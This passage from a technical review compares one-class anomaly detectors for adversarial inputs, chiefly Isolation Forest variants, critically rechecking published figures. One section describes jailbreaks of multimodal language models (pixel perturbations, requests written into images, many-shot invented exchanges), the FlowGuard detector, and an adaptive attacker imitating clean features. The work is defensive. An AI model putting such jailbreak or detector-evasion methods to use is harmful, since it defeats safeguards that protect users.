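These averages make detection look easier than it was, because Emmott and colleagues dropped every benchmark on which none of the eight algorithms did significantly better than chance. Judged by AUROC, this removed 31% of the benchmarks without irrelevant features and 52% of those with many. If we put those benchmarks back and assume that every algorithm had a mean logit of zero on them, the forest's equivalent AUROC falls from 0.71 without irrelevant features to 0.60 with many, and that of kernel density estimation falls from 0.73 to 0.57. Neither result with many irrelevant features is good, and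 the forest still leads there, but by only 0.03 instead of 0.06.

The choice of data also matters more than the choice of algorithm. In the meta-analysis, a regression explained about half of the variation in logit(AUC). Removing the source data set from the regression lowered that share by 24 percentage points, compared with 5 for the algorithm and 2 for the amount of irrelevant features. Emmott and colleagues picked four data sets to show how selection can change a ranking. On these, kernel density estimation beat Isolation Forest, with a mean logit(AUC) of 0.86 against 0.77.

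They recommend density estimates or ABOD if you are confident in your features, and Isolation Forest for "large feature spaces of unknown quality". A detector of adversarial inputs that uses raw activations is closer to the second case. However, the training data in these benchmarks included the anomalies, so the ranking may differ for detectors fitted only to clean data.

### Why the forest lost so little

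Even in Emmott and colleagues' hardest setting, about a quarter of the features were relevant, assuming all the original ones were. They also used subsamples of up to 2,048 points instead of the usual 256, which raises the usual depth limit from 8 splits to as many as 11. A path of 11 splits then has a 96% chance (1 − 0.75¹¹) of using at least one original feature, and on average 2.75 of its splits use one. If only one feature in 1,000 were informative, a path of 11 splits would use it about 1% of the time.

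The experiment is compatible with the steep losses calculated earlier, because it added far fewer irrelevant features for each relevant one. The data sets had at most 200 features before the irrelevant ones were added, and at most about 800 afterwards. A forest that copes with three irrelevant features for each relevant one could still fail with 999 for each.

Emmott and colleagues note that a simple density estimate also tends to need exponentially more data as the number of features grows, whether or not those features are useful. An isolation tree doesn't estimate a density over all the features at once, which probably explains part of the difference.

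Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, object to grouping all such difficulties under the "curse of dimensionality". They treat distance concentration, irrelevant attributes that conceal the relevant ones, and computing time as separate problems. They also divide specialised detectors into those that look for outliers in subsets of the features and those that do not. Only the first group deals with irrelevant attributes directly. Isolation Forest falls somewhere between the two groups, because each path uses a small subset of the features but the algorithm does not search for a good one.

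A feature that carries some information can still make a detector worse if that information is too weak. Consider a detector that scores inputs by their squared distance from the mean, with independent features and a small shift in each. Every new feature adds the same amount of noise, but its contribution to the signal is the square of its shift. Adding a feature therefore raises the AUROC only if its squared shift is more than about half the average for the existing features. For example, if the existing features shift by 0.4 standard deviations, a new one has to shift by at least 0.28 to help.

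Even strongly relevant features may not help an Isolation Forest if they are informative only in combination. In the earlier example of a sphere with an anomaly at its centre, every feature is relevant. Dhouib and colleagues tried scoring these points by the volume of the leaf instead of its depth, expecting the box around the isolated centre to be unusually large. This separated the anomaly well with three features, but it also stopped working as the number of features grew. They suggest that with more features, random trees become exponentially unlikely to cut in every direction around the centre.

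### Sloping splits

Extended Isolation Forest replaces the axis-parallel cut with one at a random angle. At each branch it draws a random vector n, with one component for each feature, and a random point p within the range of the data. An input x goes left if

(x − p) · n ≤ 0

and right otherwise. Because the cut can involve all the features at once, it can separate inputs that break a correlation, such as the point (3, 0) in the earlier example with two equal features.

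Hariri and colleagues measured the effect on synthetic data by training on 2,000 normal points and then adding 200 anomalies. The AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.999 for a single round cloud, from 0.869 to 0.999 for two clouds, and from 0.809 to 0.924 for the wave. The gains on real data were smaller:

| Data set | Features | Isolation Forest | Extended Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 6 | 0.859 | 0.862 |
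| Cardio | 21 | 0.888 | 0.915 |
| Ionosphere | 33 | 0.850 | 0.913 |
| Satellite | 36 | 0.714 | 0.778 |

(They list a fifth data set, ForestCover, but its results repeat those for the synthetic wave digit for digit, which is probably a copying error.)

The gains are larger on the data sets with more features, but four data sets are too few to show a trend, and none has more than 36 features. Hariri and colleagues also added no irrelevant features.

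There is good reason to doubt that sloping splits would help when a signal is diluted or a small shift is spread over many features. Suppose that clean inputs have d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that an attack moves an input by δ. The average squared shift is ‖δ‖²/d, both along a randomly chosen feature and along a direction chosen completely at random. A sloping split therefore captures no more of the shift, on average, than a split on a single feature.

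Extended forests distribute the signal over their splits differently from axis-parallel forests. If one feature in 100 moves by three standard deviations, 1% of the splits in an axis-parallel forest include the full shift and the others include none of it. In an extended forest, nearly every split includes some of the shift, but typically only about 0.3 standard deviations. The rare large shift is probably more useful, because a single cut can isolate a point that is three standard deviations out.

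Sloping splits also make the result depend on the features' units. A feature with values in the thousands will dominate the sum in (x − p) · n, whereas rescaling a feature doesn't change the scores from an axis-parallel forest. Anyone who uses Extended Isolation Forest on activations from different layers should probably standardise the activations first.

### Weights, and fewer features in each split

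If some features matter more than others, one can make the cuts more sensitive to them. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (Donhauzer, 2026) draws each cut's normal vector n from a normal distribution with covariance matrix A instead of giving every component the same variance. A larger diagonal entry for a feature makes the cuts more nearly perpendicular to that feature's axis, so they isolate its extreme values sooner. The sensitivity in a direction u of length 1 is √(uᵀAu), so a feature whose diagonal entry is 100 times larger has ten times the sensitivity.

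This addresses dilution, but the weights lose their effect when there are many features. The angle θ between n and the axis of feature i satisfies

cos θ = nᵢ / √(n₁² + n₂² + … + n_d²)

When d is large, the denominator is large and every cosine is close to zero. Suppose there are 1,000 features and the first has ten times the variance of each of the others. It accounts for only about 1% (10/1,009) of the squared length of n. To account for half, it would need 999 times the variance of each other feature, and the cuts would then depend little on any one of the other features.

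Donhauzer therefore recommends limiting how many features each split uses, an option that already existed in Extended Isolation Forest. The algorithm picks a few features at random and sets the other components of n to zero. When the favoured feature is one of five used in a split, it accounts for about 53% of the squared length of n on average.

But the important feature is one of the five in only 0.5% of the splits. Its average share over all splits is therefore 0.26%, which is lower than the 1% it had without the limit but higher than the 0.1% it would have with equal weights. The limit makes the weights matter within a split, but the algorithm doesn't pick the important feature more often. To counter dilution, the weights would also have to influence which features the algorithm picks.

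Donhauzer tested the method on two-dimensional data and on a diabetes data set with eight features. After Donhauzer gave age and a measure of hereditary risk 1,000 times the variance of the other features, the 10% of people the forest ranked most unusual had significantly higher values of both than the people flagged by an ordinary extended forest. The two groups also differed in blood pressure, which is correlated with age and hereditary risk. This confirms that the weights work as intended with few features, but the tests don't measure whether the flagged people were real anomalies.

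The bigger difficulty with a one-class detector is choosing which features to favour, because clean data doesn't show which activations an attack will disturb. Emmott and colleagues remark that someone who knows which features describe the anomalies could use a trivial rule or a supervised method instead.

### Paying more attention to a few short paths

Dhouib and colleagues leave the trees as they are and change how the forest combines them. If an anomaly is extreme on only one feature, most trees never use that feature near the root, and the few short paths disappear in the average. They replace the ordinary average of the path lengths with

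( (1/n) Σ hᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

where hᵢ is the path length in tree i, divided by the usual normalising constant, and n is the number of trees. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary average, α = 2 gives the harmonic mean, and as α grows without limit the result approaches the single shortest path.

For example, suppose an ordinary point has a path of 10 splits in all 100 trees, while an anomaly has a path of 3 splits in eight trees and 10 in the rest. The anomaly's arithmetic mean is 9.4, which is 6% below the ordinary point's 10. Its harmonic mean is 8.4, which is 16% below.

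Using the shortest path instead of the average is meant to counter dilution, and it worked well in a test designed for that problem. Dhouib and colleagues placed 127 points at random in a ten-dimensional cube and one outlier just outside it, at 1.05 on a single feature. Over 100 repetitions, the mean AUROC was 0.78 with the ordinary average and 0.98 with the shortest path.

However, the outlier was in the training data. A forest fitted only to the other 127 points could not distinguish 1.05 from the highest clean value on that feature, so a one-class detector would probably gain less.

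On 34 data sets from ADBench, a large collection of anomaly-detection benchmarks, moderate values of α (0.5, 1 and 2) improved results only slightly on average. Using only the shortest path made results considerably worse, presumably because an ordinary point often has a short path in at least one tree by chance. Dhouib and colleagues could not reproduce ADBench's published results for the standard forest, even with the benchmark's own code. The average difference was 0.06, so small differences between papers that use this benchmark may mean little.

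### Random neural networks

Deep Isolation Forest passes the data through a set of untrained neural networks with random weights and grows ordinary isolation trees on their outputs. Each output is a non-linear mixture of many original features, so a straight cut on an output can correspond to a curved boundary in the original feature space. Such a boundary could in principle enclose the empty centre of a sphere.

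The method mainly addresses the form of dilution in which a path has to split on several particular features to reveal an anomaly, because a single cut on a mixed feature can involve all of those features.

Using random networks is less promising when most features are irrelevant, because the random weights mix those in as well. If one of 1,000 independent features moves by three standard deviations, a random weighted sum of all of them typically moves by about 0.1 of its own standard deviation (3/√1000). Later non-linear steps could enlarge some differences, but they aren't fitted to pick out the ones that come from anomalies. Training the networks on clean data would be a different approach, closer to an autoencoder.

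### Isolation kernels

An isolation kernel counts how often two inputs fall into the same random cell. Ting, Zhu and colleagues claim to be the first to show that such a kernel can break the curse of dimensionality. By the curse they mean distance concentration, specifically that a point's single nearest neighbour becomes impossible to identify. They acknowledge that the curse has other effects, for example on the consistency of statistical estimates.

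The argument rests on a difference in how Gaussian and isolation kernels measure similarity. A Gaussian kernel depends smoothly on distance. If data is spread widely over a high-dimensional space, nearly all distances from a given reference point are about equal, so two different inputs have nearly the same similarity to every reference point. An isolation kernel depends only on which of ψ sampled points is closest to an input. One point is always closest, even if the relative difference in distance is tiny, so the kernel still distinguishes inputs.

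The mathematical claim applies when the cells are Voronoi cells and both the number of divisions, t, and the number of points sampled in each division, ψ, are large. Ting, Zhu and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other ways of dividing the space.

The published bound also seems to be wrong, although the conclusion probably still holds. Under the bound, the probability that two random inputs share a cell in all t divisions is at most 1/ψᵗ. But for points spread uniformly along a line, with ψ = 2 and t = 1, the probability is 7/12, which exceeds the bound of 1/2. The proof uses the chance that both inputs fall into one particular cell, without summing over all the cells. With many independent standard normal features and ψ = 2, two inputs share a cell in any one division about 61% of the time. With 200 divisions, the chance that they share a cell in every division is only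 about 1 in 10⁴³, so the kernel can still tell them apart.

The experiments support the narrower claim about neighbours. Ting, Zhu and colleagues counted how many points were as close to a query as its nearest neighbour, to within 0.5%. As they increased the number of features from 10 to 10,000, this count rose for the Gaussian kernel but stayed at about one for the isolation kernel.

The isolation kernel also did well in some classification tasks. In one synthetic data set, two clusters varied along separate sets of 5,000 features and overlapped only at the origin. A support vector machine classified every test point correctly with the isolation kernel, but only 62% with the Gaussian kernel. The results on images were much closer: the isolation kernel reached 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96% on MNIST, compared with 54% and 98% for the Gaussian kernel.

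None of these tasks was anomaly detection. The kernel also has no special protection against irrelevant features or a small shift spread over many features, because it finds the closest sampled point using ordinary distance over every feature.

The isolation kernel is also hard to tune for a one-class detector. Ting, Zhu and colleagues say that its parameter ψ needs tuning for each data set, and that it is unclear how to do this without enough labels. In their classification experiments, they chose ψ by cross-validation on labelled data. They also warn against using the kernel directly in a one-class SVM. Earlier work found that this combination performs poorly because the one-class SVM relies on a geometry that the kernel lacks. But they cite better results for other anomaly detectors built on the kernel, so the scoring rule appears to matter as much as the measure of similarity.

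## Does reducing the feature space improve detection of attacks?

Changing the forest helps only in some cases, so it may be better to change its input features. AEAE used only two features per image. FlowGuard, a newer detector, gives an Isolation Forest four features, and was also tested on the same task with single features, 100 features and a much larger set.

### FlowGuard: four features from three predictions

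*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses FlowGuard to detect jailbreaks of multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks are adversarial inputs in the usual sense, such as those made by an attack called APGD, which changes each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels. Others alter the input much more, by writing a forbidden request into the image or by putting 64 invented exchanges before the question. All of them pose the same problem for a detector fitted only to clean data.

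Before it answers, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come first. FlowGuard obtains these probabilities three times: for the question alone (P_text), for the image with the neutral request "Describe this image" (P_image), and for the question and image together (P_both). It then calculates four features:

- **Visual uniqueness**, U_v = KL(P_both ‖ P_text), is how far the image moves the prediction away from what the question alone suggests.
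- **Textual uniqueness**, U_t = KL(P_both ‖ P_image), is how far the question moves the prediction away from what the image alone suggests.
- **Redundancy**, R = 1 − JSD(P_text, P_image), is how well the two separate predictions agree. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).
- **Synergy**, S = ½[H(P_text) + H(P_image)] − H(P_both), is how much more certain the model becomes when it has both. H is the entropy, −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ, which is zero for a certain prediction and grows with uncertainty.

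The names come from partial information decomposition, a theory that divides the information in two sources into what they share, what each adds alone and what they provide only together. Calculating these parts exactly isn't feasible for distributions over a whole vocabulary, so the four features are rough substitutes.

A small example shows why one feature may not be enough. Suppose that only two first tokens are possible:

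| | Ordinary input | Conflicting input |
|---|---|---|
| P_text | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.90, 0.10) |
| P_image | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.90, 0.10) |
| P_both | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Visual uniqueness | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Textual uniqueness | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Redundancy | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Synergy | 0.45 | −0.53 |

In the second case, the question and the image suggest exactly the same answer, so redundancy is perfect. But the model becomes less certain when it receives both, and synergy is negative. A detector that used only redundancy would not flag this case.

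Yeon and colleagues fitted a 100-tree Isolation Forest to these four features from 10,000 clean image-question pairs and flagged inputs that scored above 0.5. AUROC rose from 0.865 with 100 pairs to 0.935 with 1,000 and 0.942 with 2,000, then barely improved with more. That so few pairs were enough for four features fits the earlier calculations, in which more features required more clean data.

### How many attacks does it stop?

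Yeon and colleagues mainly report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that produce a harmful answer. An attack counts as failed if the detector flags the input or the model itself refuses it. A low rate may therefore be due to a weak attack as much as to a good detector. Dividing the rate with FlowGuard by the rate without it gives the share of otherwise successful attacks that get past FlowGuard.

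On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, FlowGuard reduced the success rate of one attack that used both images and text from 96.0% to 8.7%, a relative reduction of about 91%. It reduced the success rate of a text-only attack with 64 invented exchanges from 58.4% to 14.2%, or by about 76%. The reductions for the other two text-only attacks were 83% and 78%. Text-only attacks are harder for FlowGuard because it detects problems in how the model combines images and text.

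The results were similar on other models. The average success rate over nine attacks was 7.9% on a version of LLaMA-3.1-70B with an added image encoder and 10.4% on GPT-4.1-mini, for which FlowGuard had access to only the 20 most probable tokens.

The false positive rate (FPR) is less certain. Yeon and colleagues report an FPR of 2.4% and an average drop of 2.4 percentage points in the model's accuracy on three sets of clean questions when FlowGuard is used. If a rejected question counts as a wrong answer, these figures can be equal only if the model would have answered every rejected question correctly. Its accuracy without the detector was between 56% and 82%, so the FPR is probably between 3% and 4%.

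There is also a problem with the threshold. Yeon and colleagues compared the fixed cut at 0.5 with thresholds chosen to flag a set share of the training data:

| Threshold | FPR | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Flag 1% of training data | 1.3% | 11.4% |
| Flag 5% of training data | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| Flag 10% of training data | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Fixed score of 0.5 | 2.4% | 8.2% |

They conclude that the fixed score gives a better trade-off. But all four are thresholds on the same anomaly score, and lowering a threshold can only flag more inputs. If the same data and the same forest produced every row, a threshold with an FPR of 2.4% should therefore miss between 9.5% and 11.4% of attacks. The true rate may be closer to 11% than to 8%. An error of this size would not change the main comparison with other features, where the gaps are much larger.

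### Fewer features, or better ones?

The comparison covers three single-number features and the top 100 logits, which are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, maximum confidence is the probability of the most likely token, and predictive entropy is the uncertainty of the prediction.

| Features | Number | FPR | Attack success | Successful attacks stopped |
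|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 | 11.2% | 62.1% | 7% |
| Predictive entropy | 1 | 13.8% | 58.7% | 12% |
| Maximum confidence | 1 | 14.5% | 55.4% | 17% |
| Top logits | 100 | 8.9% | 31.5% | 53% |
| FlowGuard | 4 | 2.4% | 8.3% | 88% |

The last column assumes that attacks succeed 66.7% of the time without a defence, which is the average of the published results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On this basis, perplexity stopped 7% of attacks while rejecting 11.2% of clean inputs, so flagging inputs at random would have worked slightly better. Entropy and maximum confidence were also close to random.

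Detection was much better with four features than with 100, but the detectors that used a single number did worst of all, so low dimension alone is not enough for good detection.

A single feature can still work about as well as all four. Yeon and colleagues also tested each feature separately, and synergy alone had an AUROC above 0.88 on all three collections of attacks. The full forest scored between 0.878 and 0.915 in their comparison of detectors. The choice of feature matters, however, because redundancy alone scored about 0.32 on one collection, which means attacks there usually looked more normal than clean inputs, as in the example above.

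The contrast between synergy and predictive entropy is especially informative because synergy contains the same entropy and only adds a comparison with the model's uncertainty about the question alone and the image alone. A hard question can make the model uncertain in all three cases, and the comparison removes much of this ordinary variation. Suppose an attack raises the entropy by 1 bit, but entropy varies between clean inputs with a standard deviation of 2 bits. The AUROC is then only 0.64. If subtracting the baseline reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 bits, the AUROC rises to 0.92, although the detector still uses a single feature.

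The other three features seem to help more with unusual clean inputs. Leaving out visual uniqueness lowered the AUROC by 0.150 on VizWiz, a collection of often blurred or badly framed photographs taken by blind people. Leaving out synergy lowered it by 0.125 and 0.110 on two collections of attacks.

It's hard to tell whether FlowGuard's advantage over the 100 logits comes from its smaller number of features. Its four features come from three runs of the model, so they include information about the question alone and the image alone that the logits from an ordinary run don't contain. Yeon and colleagues attribute the logits' poor results to overfitting in high dimensions, but their test can't separate that from the effect of the missing information. They also don't name the detector they trained on the logits and the single-number features, so it may not have been an Isolation Forest.

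Another control keeps the detector the same, applying FlowGuard's anomaly-detection procedure to the hidden states of the model's final layer, which contain far more than four numbers. Attack success averaged 39% over all the LLaVA-1.5-7B tests, so this version stopped only about 41% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It also lowered accuracy on clean questions by 16.5 percentage points. This is stronger evidence against using raw activations in a forest, but these features also come from a single run with the question and image together.

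A better test would collect the top logits from all three runs and give the forest those 300 numbers. If it still did much worse than with the four features, dimension would be a more convincing explanation. Another useful test would add irrelevant features to the four and measure how quickly accuracy falls.

Adding related information had little effect on detection. FlowGuard normally uses only the prediction for the first token. Using the predictions for the first ten tokens raised the AUROC from 0.942 to 0.948 but increased the time per input from 1.3 to 12.8 seconds.

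### Does the choice of detector matter with only four features?

Yeon and colleagues compared Isolation Forest with two other one-class detectors and two supervised neural networks. They trained the supervised networks on some of the attacks from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests, but on none from the other two collections, VLSafe and VLSU.

| Detector | MM-SafetyBench | VLSafe | VLSU |
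|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.885 |
| Autoencoder | 0.785 | 0.634 | 0.605 |
| One-class SVM | 0.742 | 0.591 | 0.545 |
| Supervised, four features | 0.982 | 0.612 | 0.558 |
| Supervised, logits | 0.961 | 0.724 | 0.681 |

The supervised network on the four features was the best detector of the attacks it had trained on, but it did little better than chance on VLSU. The network on the logits did better on both unseen collections, so the logits must contain useful information that the four features omit. Reducing the feature space can therefore make a supervised detector worse even if it improves an Isolation Forest.

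The one-class SVM did surprisingly poorly, given that it had only four features and thousands of clean examples to learn from. Yeon and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of multimodal features, but the features' different scales may be a cause. Redundancy cannot exceed 1, while the two uniqueness features have no upper limit and could dominate the distances that the SVM relies on. Isolation Forest doesn't have this problem. Standardising the features and trying several kernel widths might bring the SVM's results much closer to those of Isolation Forest.

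The forest's results also vary between tests. In a separate table, its AUROC is at least 0.911 for every attack on VLSU, so their average could not be 0.885. The two tables must use different clean inputs or settings, so small differences within either table mean little.

In a test against an adaptive attacker, most of the attacks that escaped detection no longer worked. However, this attacker imitated the average clean features and didn't optimise against the forest's score.

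FlowGuard appears to be a true one-class detector. Yeon and colleagues took its four features from a theory of information, fitted the forest to clean data and set the threshold without using attacks. They measured how useful each feature was only after defining all four, and dropped none.

### Selecting the features that attacks disturb

A detector can also use only some of the target model's hidden features. Choosing those features with attack examples makes the detector partly supervised, even if it is then fit only on clean data.

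Suppose an attack shifts ten of 500 independent hidden features by one standard deviation each. Squared distance from the clean mean gives an AUROC of about 0.59 when computed over all 500 features and about 0.87 when computed over only those ten. But another attack might shift ten different features, and the reduced detector would have an AUROC of 0.5 against it because it ignores those features.

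A practical version of this idea works as follows:

1. Draw a random pool of at most 500 hidden features from a layer of the target model.
2. Attack clean images with FGSM and measure how far each feature's z-score changes. The z-score is the number of standard deviations from the clean average.
3. Keep the ten features that change most.
4. Estimate how densely clean images surround a new image, using random subsets of these ten features and the image's eight nearest neighbours.
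5. Combine this density with two other scores, one from feature squeezing and one from the variance of the image along selected directions.
6. Fit a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the three scores of clean images, and flag the least probable 10%.

Although the last step requires only clean data, the second step requires attack data. The whole procedure still requires much less attack data than training a full supervised detector might.

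On CIFAR-10, the benefit of reducing the features varied widely by attack for the density score. The target model was a ResNet-50, a common deep image classifier, that had been trained on FGSM images. With ten selected features, the density score correctly classified 85% of clean and adversarial images when the attack was FGSM, but only 52% when it was DeepFool or CW, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. If the detector accepted 90% of clean images, the true positive rates (TPRs) would be about 80% and 14%.

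This seems to be a drawback of selecting features with FGSM, but the pattern was different for a ResNet-50 trained with another loss function, where accuracy was 64% for FGSM, 78% for DeepFool and 62% for CW. The features that FGSM disturbs may therefore be useful for detecting other attacks, depending on the target model.

In the combined detector, removing the density score lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points for DeepFool and 5 for CW, but made little difference for FGSM, which the other two scores already detected well. So the density score, which is partly supervised, helped most against attacks that weren't used to select its features, which is encouraging. A direct test would be to select the features using each attack in turn and compare the results with those from ten randomly chosen features.

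Choosing a layer raises the same concern as selecting individual features, because anyone who picked the best autoencoder layer from the results of Cintas and colleagues would be using attack data.

### Learning a projection from clean data

Training a network to compress the activations can avoid this, provided its training task uses only clean data. Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, attach a small auxiliary network to each of several layers in the target model, without changing the model itself. Each auxiliary network mixes the layer's channels, averages the result over all positions in the image, and scales it to unit norm. The output has 256, 512 or 768 dimensions, depending on the target model.

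For a layer with 256 channels and 56 by 56 positions, this can reduce 802,816 activations to 512 numbers. Averaging can make a consistent change much easier to detect. If an attack shifts one channel by 0.1 standard deviations at every position, and the positions vary independently, averaging all 3,136 positions divides the standard deviation by 56, so the shift becomes 5.6 standard deviations of the average. Neighbouring positions are usually correlated, so the real benefit would be smaller. If the attack instead raises half the positions and lowers the other half by the same amount, the average doesn't change.

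The auxiliary networks learn to group clean images by class. For each class there is a learned centre, and θ_j is the angle between an image's output and the centre of class j. If y is the correct class, training minimises

−log [ e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) / (e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_{j≠y} e^(s cos θ_j)) ]

The constant s controls how sharply the loss responds to angles. The margin m makes the task harder. With a margin of 29 degrees, the loss treats an image 40 degrees from its own centre as if it were 69 degrees away. Training therefore pulls each class into a tight group and pushes the groups apart. Mizrahi and colleagues expect this to make small adversarial shifts more visible.

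They choose which layers to use without using any attacks, by measuring how close clean validation images are to their own class centre compared with the other centres. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they keep the fifth through the last of 16 layers, which leaves about 6,000 numbers. This is much smaller than the original activations, but not low-dimensional like FlowGuard's four features.

Mizrahi and colleagues combine the projection with two existing detectors, because it isn't a complete detector by itself. Deep k-nearest neighbours (DKNN) checks whether an input's neighbours in different layers support the same class. Deep neural rejection (DNR) fits SVM classifiers to several layers and rejects inputs whose results are inconsistent. This comparison is fairer than FlowGuard's because each detector is tested with and without the projection, and both versions start from the same target model's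 activations.

The table shows F1 scores averaged over three data sets and three target models, for attacks with a limit of 16 brightness levels. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKNN | 77.8% | 87.7% | 80.9% | 78.1% |
| DKNN with projection | 83.0% | 93.3% | 85.8% | 83.2% |
| DNR | 69.3% | 78.8% | 78.3% | 78.7% |
| DNR with projection | 84.6% | 95.5% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
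| Feature squeezing | 85.8% | 85.9% | 64.8% | 62.5% |

DKNN improved by about five percentage points against every attack, and it improved in 30 of the 36 combinations of data set, target model and attack. This is good evidence that a learned projection can help a detector based on nearest neighbours.

DNR improved more on average, but not in every case. On a small selection of ImageNet classes with a vision transformer as the target model, the projection raised its F1 against AutoAttack from 66.4%, which is no better than flagging every input, to 96.2%. With VGG-16 as the target model on the same images, F1 fell from 98.6% to 80.0%. The projection made DNR more reliable across target models but less accurate in several cases where it had already worked well.

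At a limit of 8 levels, the results for PGD, CW and AutoAttack are similar. The published FGSM scores are doubtful. Seven of the nine scores for DKNN with the projection are identical to those for DNR with the projection, and the nine DKNN scores average 79.8%, not the reported 76.9%. Some of them were probably copied from the wrong column.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. The auxiliary networks train for up to 1,500 rounds on class labels, so they learn useful directions as well as reducing the number of features. Comparing them with a random projection to the same size would show how much of the gain comes from the training.

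Mizrahi and colleagues did use attack data to choose the threshold, though this doesn't make the features supervised. For each combination of detector, attack, target model and data set, they took the threshold with the highest F1. Someone who didn't know the attack could not do this, so the F1 scores for all the detectors in the table are optimistic compared with what a threshold set on clean data would give.

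### Comparing several random subspaces

Random projections don't need any training. Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina, in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, project activations into several small subspaces and check whether they give the same answer. For a target model called ResNet18, the steps are:

1. Record the 512 activations just before the final classification layer for a set of clean images, and average them within each class to get one prototype per class.
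2. Create eight matrices of 16 by 512 random numbers, each of which turns the 512 activations into 16 numbers.
3. For a new image, project its activations and the prototypes with each matrix, and find the nearest prototype in each subspace.
4. Calculate the share of subspaces that agree on the most common class, and flag the image if this share is below a threshold.

Drenkow and colleagues base the method on the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a suitable random projection approximately preserves the distances between points. Small errors in distance can still change which prototype is nearest when two are almost equally close. Drenkow and colleagues expect such changes more often for adversarial images, partly because a projection gives more weight to some of the manipulated features and less to others.

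How often the subspaces agree depends strongly on how much closer the image is to one prototype than to another. In a calculation with two prototypes in perpendicular directions from the image, all eight subspaces agree about 97% of the time if the squared distance to the second prototype is four times that to the first. They agree 48% of the time if it is twice as large, and 1% of the time if it is only 10% larger. The method therefore flags images that lie between classes in the activation space. It would work less well against an attack that moved an image close to the prototype of the wrong class.

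The size of each subspace mattered, as these AUROCs for ResNet18 show. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Numbers per subspace | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, CW | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.948 | 0.928 | 0.958 | 0.959 |
| 16 | 0.964 | 0.954 | 0.957 | 0.952 |
| 32 | 0.959 | 0.945 | 0.916 | 0.922 |
| 64 | 0.958 | 0.931 | 0.845 | 0.848 |
| 128 | 0.918 | 0.873 | 0.779 | 0.783 |

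Smaller subspaces worked better up to a point because they disagreed more often, not because they removed irrelevant features. The method uses this disagreement as evidence, and larger projections reduce it by preserving distances more accurately.

Using more subspaces also improved detection. With 16 features per subspace, the AUROC for CW on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.764 with two subspaces to 0.954 with eight and 0.970 with 32. The 32 subspaces have 512 features in total, as many as the original activations. The improvement therefore comes from comparing several small sets of features calculated from the activations, which doesn't require reducing the total number of features.

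Drenkow and colleagues compared the random-subspace method with one-class versions of two established detectors, one based on LID and the other on Mahalanobis distances. On CIFAR-10 under CW, both had AUROCs close to chance, at 0.540 and 0.551 respectively. The Mahalanobis detector did poorly largely because the calibration set had only about 400 clean images, and a covariance matrix for 512 features estimated from so few images can't be inverted without some adjustment. With ten times as much clean data, its AUROC rose to 0.860, while the random-subspace method stayed at about 0.957. Estimating class averages takes much less data than estimating a covariance matrix, so the method's main advantage may be that it works with few clean images.

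Drenkow and colleagues also evaluate only pairs in which the target model labels the clean image correctly and the adversarial one incorrectly. This excludes clean images that the model gets wrong, which often lie between classes, where this method is most likely to raise false alarms. The AUROC is therefore probably higher than it would be on all clean inputs.

Detection was worse on harder tasks. On mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the AUROC was between 0.744 and 0.790 for attacks designed to fool the target model, even with 32 subspaces and 2,000 clean images. On CIFAR-10, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label were harder to detect. The AUROC was between 0.858 and 0.885 for PGD, CW and a third attack, but only 0.517 and 0.528 for FGSM on two target models.

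Neither the random matrices nor the prototypes depend on attacks, and the owner can set the threshold using only clean images. The choice of 16 numbers and eight subspaces may have depended on the attacks, because Drenkow and colleagues report how several settings performed on the test attacks but not how they chose between them. On CIFAR-10 the size hardly matters, because any size from 8 to 64 gives an AUROC above 0.92 for both attacks in the table. On SVHN, a user without attack data who chose 64 instead of 16 would lose about 0.1 in AUROC.

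## How do one-class detectors compare with supervised ones?

Training on attacks usually makes a detector better at catching them. Measuring this benefit requires keeping the features fixed and changing only the training, because better features also improve detection. Two studies from the early 2020s did this. In one, a supervised detector's AUROC was on average 0.115 higher than an Isolation Forest's. In the other, the supervised advantage was between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the features. But both studies tested the supervised detectors on attacks they had trained on, and much of the advantage can disappear when the attack is new.

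### Autoencoders on the hidden layers

Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, attached a separate autoencoder to each of several hidden layers of an image classifier. Each autoencoder compresses the layer's activations into a latent code of 64 numbers and reconstructs the activations from it. It is also trained to make the codes of clean images follow a chosen distribution, typically Gaussian, so a code with an unusually large L2 norm is a sign that the input is abnormal.

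They took two features from each autoencoder: the reconstruction error and the norm of the latent code. With four autoencoders on a DenseNet, this gives eight features per image. They then trained two kinds of detector:

- The supervised detector is an ordinary two-class support vector machine (SVM). It trains on 10% of a labelled test set that includes adversarial images, and they evaluated it on the other 90%.
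- The one-class detector is an Isolation Forest fitted only to clean training images.

They tested both detectors on two target models and three data sets: CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table averages the published AUROCs over these six combinations, with both detectors using the same features.

| Attack | Supervised SVM | Isolation Forest | Gap |
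|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.998 | 0.941 | 0.057 |
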